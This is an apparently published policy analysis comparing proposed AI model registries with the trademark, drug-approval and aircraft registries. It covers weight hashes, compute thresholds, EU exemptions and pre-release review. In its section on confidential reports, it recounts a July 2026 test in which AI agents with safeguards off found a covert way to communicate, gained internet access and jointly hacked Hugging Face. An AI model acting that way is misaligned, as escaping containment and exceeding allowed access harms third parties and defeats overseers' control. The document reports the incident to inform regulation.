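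Filing planned changes in advance is useful for software that changes often. The FDA lets makers of medical devices submit a plan for future changes, such as retraining, with the device application. An update that follows the plan and meets its preset criteria needs no new application. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on how to describe fine-tuned models, notes that nonbinding FDA guidance recommends recording an update that fails the criteria and not releasing it. Listing a model does not approve it, so an AI registry would not need the FDA's full process. It could ask developers to state in advance which kinds of update they expect to make routinely, and require a full filing for anything else.

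### What a hash of the weights can prove

A cryptographic hash would give each version an exact identifier. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

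A developer could therefore file the hash and keep the weights to itself. In a later dispute, an inspector with access to the stored weights could recompute the hash to check whether they are the ones the developer registered. For a model with public weights, anyone could check a download in the same way. Because the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, it is one of the few technical details a registry could hold without becoming a target for thieves.

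Matching hashes are strong evidence that two model files are identical, but different hashes don't show that the models are unrelated. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, as does changing one weight by an amount too small to affect the model's answers, so someone who stole a model could hide the match in seconds. A hash also cannot show that a fine-tuned or compressed copy descends from a particular original, so the registry has to ask whoever files the entry to name the parent model. Nor does a hash show who made the file or whether the model is dangerous.

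A hash also does not cover everything that shapes a model's behaviour. Developers and their customers steer models with standing instructions, filters and connected tools, none of which are in the weights. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a catalogue of ways to avoid the AI Act's duties, describes how a company using a high-risk system might steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect were the same. Companies could get around a registry that tracked only weights in the same way.

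The most serious limit is that customers cannot hash the weights of a model they reach over the internet, because the weights sit on the developer's servers. A company could therefore register one file and serve another. Detecting this would require inspecting the servers or using hardware that signs a statement of which file it has loaded. Without either, officials could check the company's claim about which file it serves only after an incident, and only if the company had kept the file.

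### One model, five sets of weights

Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 3 × 10^26 operations, publishes the weights and serves the model online under the name Atlas. It fine-tunes a second version for programming. A legal software company downloads the base weights and fine-tunes its own version on contracts, using 10^23 operations. The laboratory then releases a compressed copy of Atlas for laptops. Months later, it trains the base model further and switches its online service to the new weights without announcing the change or renaming the model.

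There are now five sets of weights, and the number of entries depends on the rule.

| Unit of registration | Entries | Record of the silent update | The legal company's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, as in New York | 1 | None | No entry, because the company has not used 10^26 operations itself |
| The model from pre-training onwards, as in the EU | 1 | Only in documentation that the AI Office can request | No entry, because a third of the original computing would be 10^26 operations |
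| The family, as McKernon and colleagues propose | 1 full filing, plus names for the programming and compressed versions | None until the next twice-yearly check, because no name has changed | Outside the laboratory's family; needs its own filing only if the registry counts computing inherited from the laboratory |
| Each set of weights, identified by hash | 5 | Its own entry | Its own entry, filed by the company |

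Only the last rule records the silent update when it happens, but it would be unworkable if every version needed a full entry. Laboratories let customers fine-tune models on the laboratories' servers, and a popular service could create thousands of versions, each with its own weights. The rule would also cover hobbyists who publish fine-tuned models.

The family rule comes closest to a workable design, but it needs one change. McKernon and colleagues would have developers add later versions by name, which would miss the update in the example because it has no new name. A registry could instead require a short entry for each set of weights that a developer releases or starts serving to the public, giving the date, the parent model, the hash and the product names it runs under. The full filing would still cover the whole family. Developers that serve models to millions of people must already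 know which weights are running, so the extra work would be small. Private fine-tunes for single customers could stay off the list unless they passed a computing or behaviour threshold.

The legal company's version is the hardest case, because under three of the four rules nobody has clearly registered it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out options that would put more of the burden on the original laboratory, such as monitoring fine-tuning on its servers for signs of weapons work, reporting prohibited changes to the regulator, and cutting off customers who make them. These options work only while the laboratory holds the weights. The Commission also treats control of the weights as a potentially important factor in deciding who has modified a model. If the legal company had fine-tuned Atlas on the laboratory's servers, its version might count as the laboratory's own.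 Once the weights are public, only the company that made the changes can answer for them, so that company should supply the register entry.

### What auditors found in the aircraft registry

The usefulness of a registry entry depends on the accuracy of the name on it. For decades, the FAA has accepted most of what aircraft owners say about themselves, and auditors have examined the results several times.

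Much of the trouble involves trusts. A foreigner who is not allowed to register an aircraft in the United States can transfer it to a trust with an American trustee, who holds legal title and registers it. The foreigner can keep all the financial benefit but may hold no more than a quarter of the power to direct the trustee. NBAA (2014), the business aviation association, mentions ordinary reasons for using these trusts, such as lenders' requirements, the wish to have an aircraft inspected under FAA rules, and the fact that a listed company's shareholders may be mostly American at some times and not at others.

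The DOT Office of Inspector General (2013), the Transportation Department's internal auditor, estimated that registrations were incomplete for about 5,600 aircraft held in trust for foreigners, 54 per cent of the total. Auditors drew a random sample of 68 of the 10,292 registrations and found 37 incomplete, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA pilot, aircraft register full of holes*. With a sample that small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4,400 to 6,800, and even the lower figure is over 40 per cent of the total. King (2014) reported in *Management Advisory on Registration of Aircraft to U.S. Citizen Trustees* that the missing items included the identities of the people who set up the trusts and of those who benefited from them. Further work showed that in some cases the trustees did not have this information either. Skift reported that the 2013 audit also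 found 130 cases of aircraft registered several times to different entities, a tiny share of some 350,000, though such duplicates could make it harder to find an owner after a crash.

GAO reviewed the whole registry seven years later and found that FAA staff checked whether forms were complete and consistent, but did not verify applicants' identities, ownership or addresses. Of the 294,221 aircraft registered in 2018, 54,549 belonged to limited liability companies. GAO estimated that about 2,300 belonged to likely shell companies, 3,300 to trusts for foreigners and 4,200 to companies whose foreign shareholders had transferred their voting rights to American trustees. These categories overlap. The earlier audit found 10,292 aircraft in trusts for foreigners, so many more than GAO that the two must have counted differently. More than 2,000 addresses were mail drops with no physical address,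 which the rules forbid.

In one case GAO describes, an applicant registered an aircraft to a company with two members, a "John Doe" and a man whose identity had been stolen, and the entry stood for about a year. In another, an aircraft broker forged signatures to register more than 20 aircraft he did not own, then pledged 22 as collateral for a $3 million bank loan. One rightful owner told investigators that he could not fly his aircraft for two years as a result. In a third case, a foreign government seized a US-registered aircraft on drug charges and operated it until it crashed. The FAA wrote to the owner repeatedly, but the address belonged to an agent paid to receive legal papers, who refused the letters. GAO chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the registry fails.

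The checks were weak mostly for practical reasons. FAA officials told GAO that they had the authority to collect information for verification but lacked the tools and money. The registration fee had been $5 since 1964, when $5 was worth about $41 in 2019 prices, and did not cover the cost of processing a form.

The FAA has been slow to fix its aircraft registry. It accepted all 15 of GAO's recommendations, but GAO counts only four as carried out: two on assessing the risk of fraud, one on a strategy to reduce it, and one on making files searchable, which the FAA finished in March 2024. Most of the rest, including verifying eligibility, raising fees and checking owners against sanctions lists, were still open at GAO's last updates that spring. A new online system, launched in December 2022, checks applicants' details with an outside service but does not permanently store most of them. This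 should stop some false identities from being registered, but it leaves investigators little to search later. The Senate Drug Caucus' *Criminal Exploitation of the Federal Aviation Administration Registry* (2024), which draws on federal court records, describes criminals still using shell companies and foreigners' trusts, and traces congressional complaints about the registry back to 1988.

### Who owns an AI developer

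New York will also rely on what registrants say about themselves, but it will be better placed to check them than the aircraft registry is. The state charges registrants the whole cost of running the scheme, while the aircraft registry still charges a fee set in 1964. New York will also have only a handful of companies to check, compared with 71,000 aircraft applications a year. An official could compare each statement with company records and press reports in a few days, and Article 44-B does not stop the office from doing so after filing.

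The main risk for AI is that a developer's statement will be accurate but uninformative; an invented identity is less of a concern. New York's 5 per cent threshold for naming the owners of private companies is much lower than the 25 per cent that US banks use for corporate customers. But the banks must also identify a person who controls the company, whatever that person owns, and New York's list of required items does not include this. The people who control an AI company can be different from those who own it. Anthropic, for example, lets a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office could add a question about who appoints the board.

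The office could also ask for the names of the people behind any investment fund on the list, and give each owner a common identifier, as GAO recommended for aircraft. An investor who held 6 per cent of each of two rival laboratories through differently named funds would then appear as one investor.

The aircraft registry records owners, not operators, but the FAA expects owners to know who is flying the aircraft and where. It expects certain owners to supply, within five business days, details of the operator, crew and flights on a given date. A similar duty would suit developers whose models run on other companies' servers. They could keep a current list of hosts and produce it on request, instead of filing every host with the registry. A developer that has published its weights could not do this, because it has no way of knowing who runs them.

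### What to publish and what to keep back

In 1988, Congress told the FAA to require driver's licence numbers from individuals and tax numbers from companies. The agency proposed a rule in 1990 but withdrew it in 2005, arguing among other things that holding such data would force it to restrict public access to files that buyers and lenders rely on. A registry can avoid this by showing some fields to everyone and others only to officials, as the FAA now plans to do. The files were public, but until recently people could read the trust agreements in them only on site in Oklahoma City or on request, and nobody could search them for a name that appeared in several.

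For AI, the public part of the record should cover what outsiders can use or check: the responsible company, its models and their versions, release dates, hashes of public weights, and whether the entry is current. Hashes of closed weights would be less useful because outsiders couldn't check them, though their dates would still show customers when the model behind a name had changed. Contact details, security arrangements and the results of dangerous-capability tests should stay with officials. Whether to publish owners' names is less clear. Journalists and rivals are good at spotting an implausible owner, but private investors have a legitimate interest in discretion. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the names of those who hold large stakes and keep home addresses confidential.

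New York's most sensitive papers are the summaries of risk from models that companies use internally. The office may share these summaries and incident reports with other government bodies under section 1422 (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026), after weighing factors such as the severity of an incident and the need to coordinate. From 2028 it must also send the governor and senior legislators a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated information about incidents. Because the scheme covers so few companies, a reader who follows the news may still be able to guess which company was involved in an incident.

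Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states could share confidential reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulation. New York is well placed for this because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, and state financial regulators already exchange confidential files on companies that several of them supervise. To show why states should see such reports, Narayan cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were running on an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet and worked together to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

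A registry that covers only released models would have no entry for the main model in that incident. States exchanging reports about it would need a shared confidential label. Otherwise, two states could file it under different descriptions. New York exempts any report it passes on from its own Freedom of Information Law, but that exemption binds only New York agencies. A summary that New York restricts to authorised staff could therefore become a public record in another state, unless that state's law or a written agreement protects it.

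## Who must register, when, and in which class

The rules on who must register, and when, determine whether officials have an entry for a model like the one in OpenAI's July test. A registry also needs classes, because a firm with a minor product should have to submit less information than a firm with a dangerous one. Trademark offices let applicants choose their classes. Drug regulators sort products by the evidence each one needs, and aviation regulators rely heavily on weight and size.

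### Trademark classes and overlong lists

Most trademark offices use the Nice Classification, named after the French city where countries agreed on it in 1957. It has 45 classes, 34 for goods and 11 for services. Clothing is in class 25, for example, and downloadable software in class 9. Applicants choose their classes and pay a fee for each. Classes help staff organise their searches, but an owner's rights depend mainly on the goods or services the owner lists within each class.

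A longer list of goods gives a trademark owner wider rights, so applicants claim goods they do not sell. In a pilot that began in 2012, the US trademark office asked the owners of 500 registrations to prove that they used their marks on particular goods, and about half could not. In Britain, the broadcaster Sky registered its name for goods that included whips and bleaching preparations, and sued the software company SkyKick. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an applicant can be acting in bad faith if it claims goods it does not intend to sell.

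Offices have also responded by charging more for broader applications. Until 2016 the EU's basic fee covered three classes, but applicants now pay for each one. Since January 2025 the US office has charged $350 per class, plus $200 if applicants write their own description of their goods or services instead of choosing from the office's list, and another $200 for every 1,000 characters after the first 1,000.

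In *Are We Running Out of Trademarks?* (2018), the legal scholars Beebe and Fromer studied all 6.7 million US applications filed from 1985 to 2016. They found that the supply of unclaimed words was shrinking and that more owners were sharing each claimed word. The trademark office was refusing a growing share of applications because the mark resembled an existing one, and applicants were turning to longer and more complex names. By contrast, firms that already held registrations had very low refusal rates. According to NYU Law's *An Inconvenient (Intellectual Property) Truth*, only three of the 1,000 most common English words were not in an active registered trademark: "although", "showed" and "seemed".

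Beebe and Fromer suggested stricter enforcement of the duty to use a mark and higher fees in crowded sectors. Ouellette (2018), in *Does Running Out of (Some) Trademarks Matter?*, praised their data but urged caution about reform until someone had measured the costs and benefits. The evidence that the register is crowded is much stronger than the evidence of how much harm the crowding does.

An entry in an AI registry would not stop anyone else from registering, so crowding matters less than it does for trademarks. A trademark applicant gains from claiming too much, but an AI developer gains from claiming a class with few duties or from not registering at all. Higher fees for the stricter classes would strengthen that incentive.

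### Drug routes and aircraft weights

A company with a new active ingredient must send the FDA full reports of studies showing that the drug is safe and effective, usually including large clinical trials. The maker of a generic copy files a shorter application without repeating the trials. The maker must show that the copy has the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form as the original and reaches the blood at nearly the same rate and in nearly the same amount. The FDA compares the two products' average peak concentration and total exposure, and the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must normally lie between 80 and 125 per cent on each measure. A third route lets an applicant rely partly on studies by others.

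Many non-prescription medicines, such as antacids, need no application. The FDA publishes a monograph for each type, which sets the permitted ingredients, doses and label wording, and a company may sell any product that conforms to it.

These routes are hard to game because they depend largely on a product's chemistry, which the FDA can test. The border between drugs and dietary supplements depends much more on what the seller claims. A supplement needs no approval, but claiming that it treats arthritis would make it a drug, so sellers use permitted claims such as "supports joint health" instead. The EU's rules for AI products depend on "intended purpose", which gives sellers a similar incentive to word their claims carefully.

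The FAA's normal category covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds or less. Larger ones must generally meet the stricter standards of the transport category. Anyone can check seats and weight, but manufacturers design to the limits. Recreational drones under 250 grams need no registration in the United States, and in 2019 the manufacturer DJI launched one that weighed 249 grams. It sold a 199-gram version in Japan, where the limit was then 200. Staying under these limits made the drones somewhat safer, because a lighter drone does less damage when it falls. But a developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid a threshold of 10^26 gives up almost nothing, and its model is no safer.

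### Why AI laws count training operations

A developer can estimate a model's training computation before the run begins. For a transformer, the design behind most language models, the total is roughly:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the parameter. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below New York's. An inspector can check the figure independently by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of capacity they used.

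Computing is also expensive, so a high compute threshold spares small firms and most universities from registering. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable, though the link is loose. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a compute threshold as most useful for identifying models that need closer review, because better data and new designs can improve a model without extra computing.

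DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how large this effect can be. It has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the same formula, less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek reported higher scores than Llama on most of the standard tests it ran, yet a register with the EU's threshold would include Llama and omit DeepSeek-V3.

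Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, widens the gap because the new model acquires much of the stronger one's ability with far less computing. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count the operations used to produce synthetic training data, but these are usually a small fraction of those used to train the stronger model. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The final law's definition has no such clause.

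Many recent models also perform better when they work through a problem at length before answering. A count of training operations leaves out this computation because it happens when a customer uses the model. Reinforcement learning after the main training run is less of a problem because New York and the EU both count it.

A corporate group might also split a model's training between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues with another 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but New York defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Read literally, the definition covers neither company. A court might well look past the arrangement, but lawmakers could settle the matter by adding up affiliates' computing, as New York already does with their revenue.

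### How many models a threshold catches

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reported about 30 public models above 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Those counts are now twenty months old. By extrapolating from past growth, the paper forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
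| Above 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast depends on past trends continuing, but even its lower bounds imply several times as many models as in 2025. This growth would affect New York less than the EU, because New York registers companies with large revenues and several of the models will come from the same company. The EU has to deal with each model, and each brings its provider extra duties. Article 51, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law.

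A threshold could instead rise as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated that between 6 and 35 models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run at any time, with the median staying between 14 and 16. This would keep the registry's workload steady, but a regulator would have to learn the size of the largest run, which may be secret, and publish a figure. A model would also drop off the register whenever a rival trained a much larger one, even though it would be no less dangerous. A moving threshold therefore suits a registry meant to show officials the most advanced models, but a registry used to trace the model behind an accident has to keep old entries.

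### Capability, revenue and use as tests

A registry could base registration on what a model can do. This is formally the EU's test, since the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities. The annex that guides the Commission's own designations lists benchmark results, autonomy and the tools a model can use. A capability test would catch a distilled model that a compute threshold misses, but its results arrive only after training, and they depend on how hard the tester tries. A developer that runs its own tests has a reason to put in less effort if a high score brings new duties.

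The same annex also uses reach as a criterion, presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach is a good guide to how many people a fault could affect, but it is little help in judging the risk from a model that one criminal group could misuse, or one that only its developer's staff can run.

| Test | When the answer is known | Main way to avoid it | Best use |
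|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before the run starts | Distillation, more efficient designs, dividing the work among affiliates | A first filter for models |
| Capability | After training and testing | Weak or few tests | Adding models that the compute filter misses |
| Revenue | At the end of the financial year | None needed by a well-funded firm with few sales | Deciding who pays fees |
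| Number of users | After release | Keeping the model inside the company, or selling to a few customers | Finding widespread products |
| Purpose | When the provider describes the product | Careful wording | Products for sensitive tasks such as hiring |

Compute is still the best first filter because it is the only one of these tests that can be applied before a model exists. A law that relies on it also needs another way to cover models, such as the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. That power would work better if developers had to report dangerous abilities regardless of how much compute they used.

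### Training, internal use or release

Release is the easiest trigger for registration to enforce, because outsiders can see it happen. McKernon and colleagues chose public release, but that lets a company offer a model to a few hundred selected customers for months before having to register it.

Release also no longer marks the point at which a model becomes powerful or widely used, because developers' own staff now use stronger models than the ones they sell. The AI Act deals with this poorly. Article 52's notification deadline can fall during training, but the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed there. A developer that plans to release a model may therefore have to notify the Commission early, while one that keeps the model for its own staff may never have to. A recital to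 the Act exempts purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory whose unreleased model writes the code for its products may or may not qualify for this exemption.

Aircraft law has no such gap. A manufacturer must register a prototype before its first flight, even if it never sells one.

An AI law could similarly require registration when a company first uses a model internally, but it would have to define "use". A definition that excluded testing would not have covered the July incident, which happened during a test, while one that included testing would make companies register experimental versions that they soon discard.

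The start of training is a clearer trigger, since a run that will exceed the threshold takes months of planning and a large budget. Two filings would meet McKernon and colleagues' objection that a developer knows too little then. The developer would first send a confidential notice giving the amount of computing planned, the expected completion date and a contact. It would file the full entry when the model is complete or when anyone outside the training team first uses it, whichever comes first. Companies cancel runs or change their size, so developers would have to correct some notices. The timing of a run is also valuable to competitors, which is a reason for officials to publish nothing until release.

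### The EU lets providers classify themselves

The EU's database for high-risk AI systems covers finished products and classifies them by purpose. An annex to the AI Act lists the sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition. Under Article 49, a provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

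Some products in these areas do little harm. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk, despite being on the list, if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
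- prepares for an assessment in one of the listed areas

A tool that converts CVs into a standard layout might be exempt from high-risk status, but one that scores applicants on their personal history would not be, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider claiming the exemption must record its reasoning before sale and show it to national authorities on request. The provider does not need prior approval but must still register the system.

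In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed dropping the duty to register these exempted systems but keeping the duty to document the reasoning for the exemption. The Commission wanted to reduce the burden on companies whose products do only narrow or procedural tasks. It published no impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, welcomed relief from a "disproportionate administrative burden", given that the systems pose no significant risk.

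This argument assumes that providers have classified their systems correctly, which the register helps others to check. The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), from the EU's data protection authorities, warned that deleting the duty to register would encourage providers to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". It added that interpretations of the exemption already differed, and that customers could use the entries to check a product before buying it. An authority can request documentation, but that is little help if it has never heard of the system. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights group EDRi, described a joint letter from 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals, and argued that the change risked turning the Act into self-regulation to save each company about €100.

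The Council and Parliament kept the duty to register systems that providers consider exempt, after what the law firm Paul Weiss describes as pushback from the data protection authorities. The final regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt, or list the countries where they sell it. They must still give their contact details, the system's name, status and intended purpose, and which of the four conditions they rely on.

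The compromise preserves the most valuable part of the entry, the fact that the system exists and its provider has claimed an exemption, but it removes more than the small saving justifies. The summary was the only place where the public could read the provider's reasoning. Readers can still compare the stated purpose with the condition, and would notice if a tool for ranking tenants claimed to perform a narrow procedural task, but a vague description of the purpose would make that comparison impossible. Without the list of countries, a national authority will also find it harder to tell which entries concern its own market.

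A provider can still avoid the register by denying that its product has a listed use, since it then claims no exemption and files nothing. According to Paul Weiss, under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, a general clause forbidding high-risk uses will not be enough to escape the high-risk class if the product's manuals, examples or marketing make such a use foreseeable. Under the draft, a provider also cannot split an AI agent into harmless-looking steps and claim the exemption for each, because the agent is assessed as a whole.

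None of this has been tested in practice, because the classification rules for listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027. After that, the quality of the register will depend on whether national authorities compare the entries with the products. The law does not require anyone to check an exemption before the entry appears.

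## Examination before entry

Trademark, drug and aviation authorities check claims before acting on them, and have done so long enough for researchers and accident investigators to learn a good deal about what the checks miss. Only the trademark check is examination in the strict sense, meaning a registry's own review of a filing before the entry takes effect. The drug and aircraft checks are approvals, but people who want governments to vet AI models usually have one of them in mind.

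The scale of the work differs enormously. These are approximate figures for the United States.

| | Trademark | New drug | New airliner design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 750,000 classes of goods or services a year | 50 novel drugs approved a year | A handful a decade, plus many amended designs |
| Time | A year from filing to registration | 8 to 12 months of review, after several years of trials | Five years or more |
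| Fee | $350 per class | $4.7 million for an application with clinical data (fiscal 2026) | None |
| Main cost to the applicant | Legal help | Trials; the median estimate is about $1 billion per drug, counting failures and the cost of capital | Design analysis, ground tests and test flights |

### Trademarks and faked proof of use

The examining attorney compares a new mark with earlier ones mainly by how alike they are in look, sound and meaning, and by how closely the goods are related, though a 1973 court decision lists thirteen factors. A descriptive word would also fail, such as "Creamy" for yogurt, but "Apple" is acceptable for computers because the word has nothing to do with them. An owner can overcome an objection that a word is descriptive by showing that buyers have come to associate it with one company, and the office may accept five years of exclusive use as proof.

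The applicant must also prove use with a specimen, such as a photograph of a label on the goods or a web page that sells them. An attorney who finds a problem must explain it in writing, and the applicant has three months to reply. The applicant can appeal a final refusal to a board and then to a federal court.

The attorney sees only a picture, which is easy to fake. In *Fake Trademark Specimens* (2020), Beebe and Fromer sampled applications filed from China in 2017 that claimed existing use and covered only clothing. They estimated that 66.9 per cent included a fabricated specimen, such as a stock photograph with a brand name pasted onto it. The office approved 59.8 per cent of the fakes for publication and registered 38.9 per cent of them, so about 26 per cent of all applications in the group became registrations based on false evidence. Beebe and Fromer chose a group already under suspicion,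 so the figure can't be applied to the register as a whole. They also had to judge from the images, so they would have missed skilled forgeries.

The office has since required foreign applicants to hire a US lawyer, and it asks for the address and date of any web page submitted as evidence that a trademark is in use. Some filing firms responded by borrowing lawyers' names and credentials. In August 2025 the office threw out more than 52,000 applications and registrations linked to a single firm in Asia.

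AI helps both trademark examiners and applicants. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector* (Katyal and Kesari, 2020) tested the trademark office's own search engine against private ones that use machine learning and found that the official one often gave incomplete results. Markify, one of the private firms compared, funded the work, though Katyal and Kesari say it had no influence on the findings. The office replaced its search engine in 2023. Better searching helps honest applicants avoid filings that would be refused. But Katyal and Kesari also treat registration as an adversarial problem, in which an applicant who knows how the software measures similarity can adjust a mark until the software stops flagging it.

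Specimens are a harder problem. The fakes of 2017 were often easy to spot because many applicants had edited the same photograph. An image generator can now produce a different, plausible picture for every application, and an examiner cannot tell that it is fake by looking at it. The office would need evidence that is harder to fabricate, such as sales records. AI registries have the same problem. A developer's written account of its own safety tests is a kind of specimen, and an official who cannot run the model has little way to tell a careful account from an invented one.

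### What drug review finds and misses

A company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and wait thirty days before giving a new drug to people. Phase 1 trials, usually in 20 to 100 volunteers, look for side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials typically enrol 300 to 3,000 patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Before the trial, the company fixes the outcome it will compare, called the endpoint, such as survival or blood pressure.

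The company then applies for approval, and the agency has sixty days to reject an incomplete file. After that, physicians, statisticians and chemists review the application. They can reanalyse the data from individual patients instead of relying on the company's summary, and inspectors visit factories and some trial sites. The agency aims to finish within another ten months, or six if the drug would be a significant improvement on existing treatments. If it refuses approval, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies.

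Trials of this size cannot detect rare harms. If a drug injures a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance of seeing no injuries among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no injuries therefore rules out only rates above one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. A drug with that rate could injure 20,000 people if 20 million took it.

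Common harms can also go undetected if they resemble ordinary illness. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Five years later a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

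Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. In 71 of them, or 32 per cent, a safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety notice. Only three drugs were withdrawn. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Problems were more common among drugs approved close to the agency's deadline, as Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). FDA staff disputed some of the data in the earlier study, but the later one reached a similar result with different drugs. Neither study proves that haste caused the problems, because difficult applications may be more likely to run up against the deadline.

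Critics of drug review argue that it keeps useful drugs off the market. Before 1962 a company had to show only that a drug was safe. Congress then also required proof that it worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the change to about 16 a year after it. He saw little evidence that the law had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

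Peltzman's critics pointed out that the decline began before 1962, and that counting new drugs gives a trivial variant the same weight as a major advance. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate the law's effect from the general slowdown by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. That evidence suggests regulation did real damage, but less than Peltzman's before-and-after comparison implied.

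Peltzman's claim about ineffective drugs has held up less well. The 1962 law ordered a review of drugs already on the market, and by 1984 the FDA had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products, nearly a third, as ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing them for decades without discovering that they were ineffective.

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while additional unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. The fees therefore seem to have been worthwhile, despite some mistakes.

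### The Boeing 737 MAX

To certify a new design, the FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one. The manufacturer then does the analysis and runs the ground and flight tests. The FAA reviews the results, flies some of the tests itself and issues a type certificate.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. GAO has estimated that these delegates carry out more than 90 per cent of certification work. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

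Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of a design from 1967, so many unchanged parts did not have to meet the newest rules. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions and relied on one sensor at a time. It first let MCAS move the tail's stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but did not update the safety assessment it had given the FAA, and it persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, after five years and 110,000 hours of work by its staff. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators grounded the fleet for about twenty months.

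The hours the FAA spent certifying the Boeing 737 MAX show that its review was more than a formality. But its engineers examined a version of the flight-control software that Boeing had since replaced, and the people best placed to notice worked for Boeing. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems and gave the FAA a say in which individuals act on its behalf.

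Delegation has a decent record overall. US airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash, flying mostly aircraft that the FAA had certified through delegation. Delegation worked because the FAA and manufacturers share decades of detailed rules and accident reports, so a delegate usually knows what the FAA would want. Delegates at an AI company would have no comparable rules to apply.

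### China's filing system

China has examined AI services before release since August 2023, on a larger scale than anyone else. Its rules cover public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. They exempt tools that a company uses only internally.

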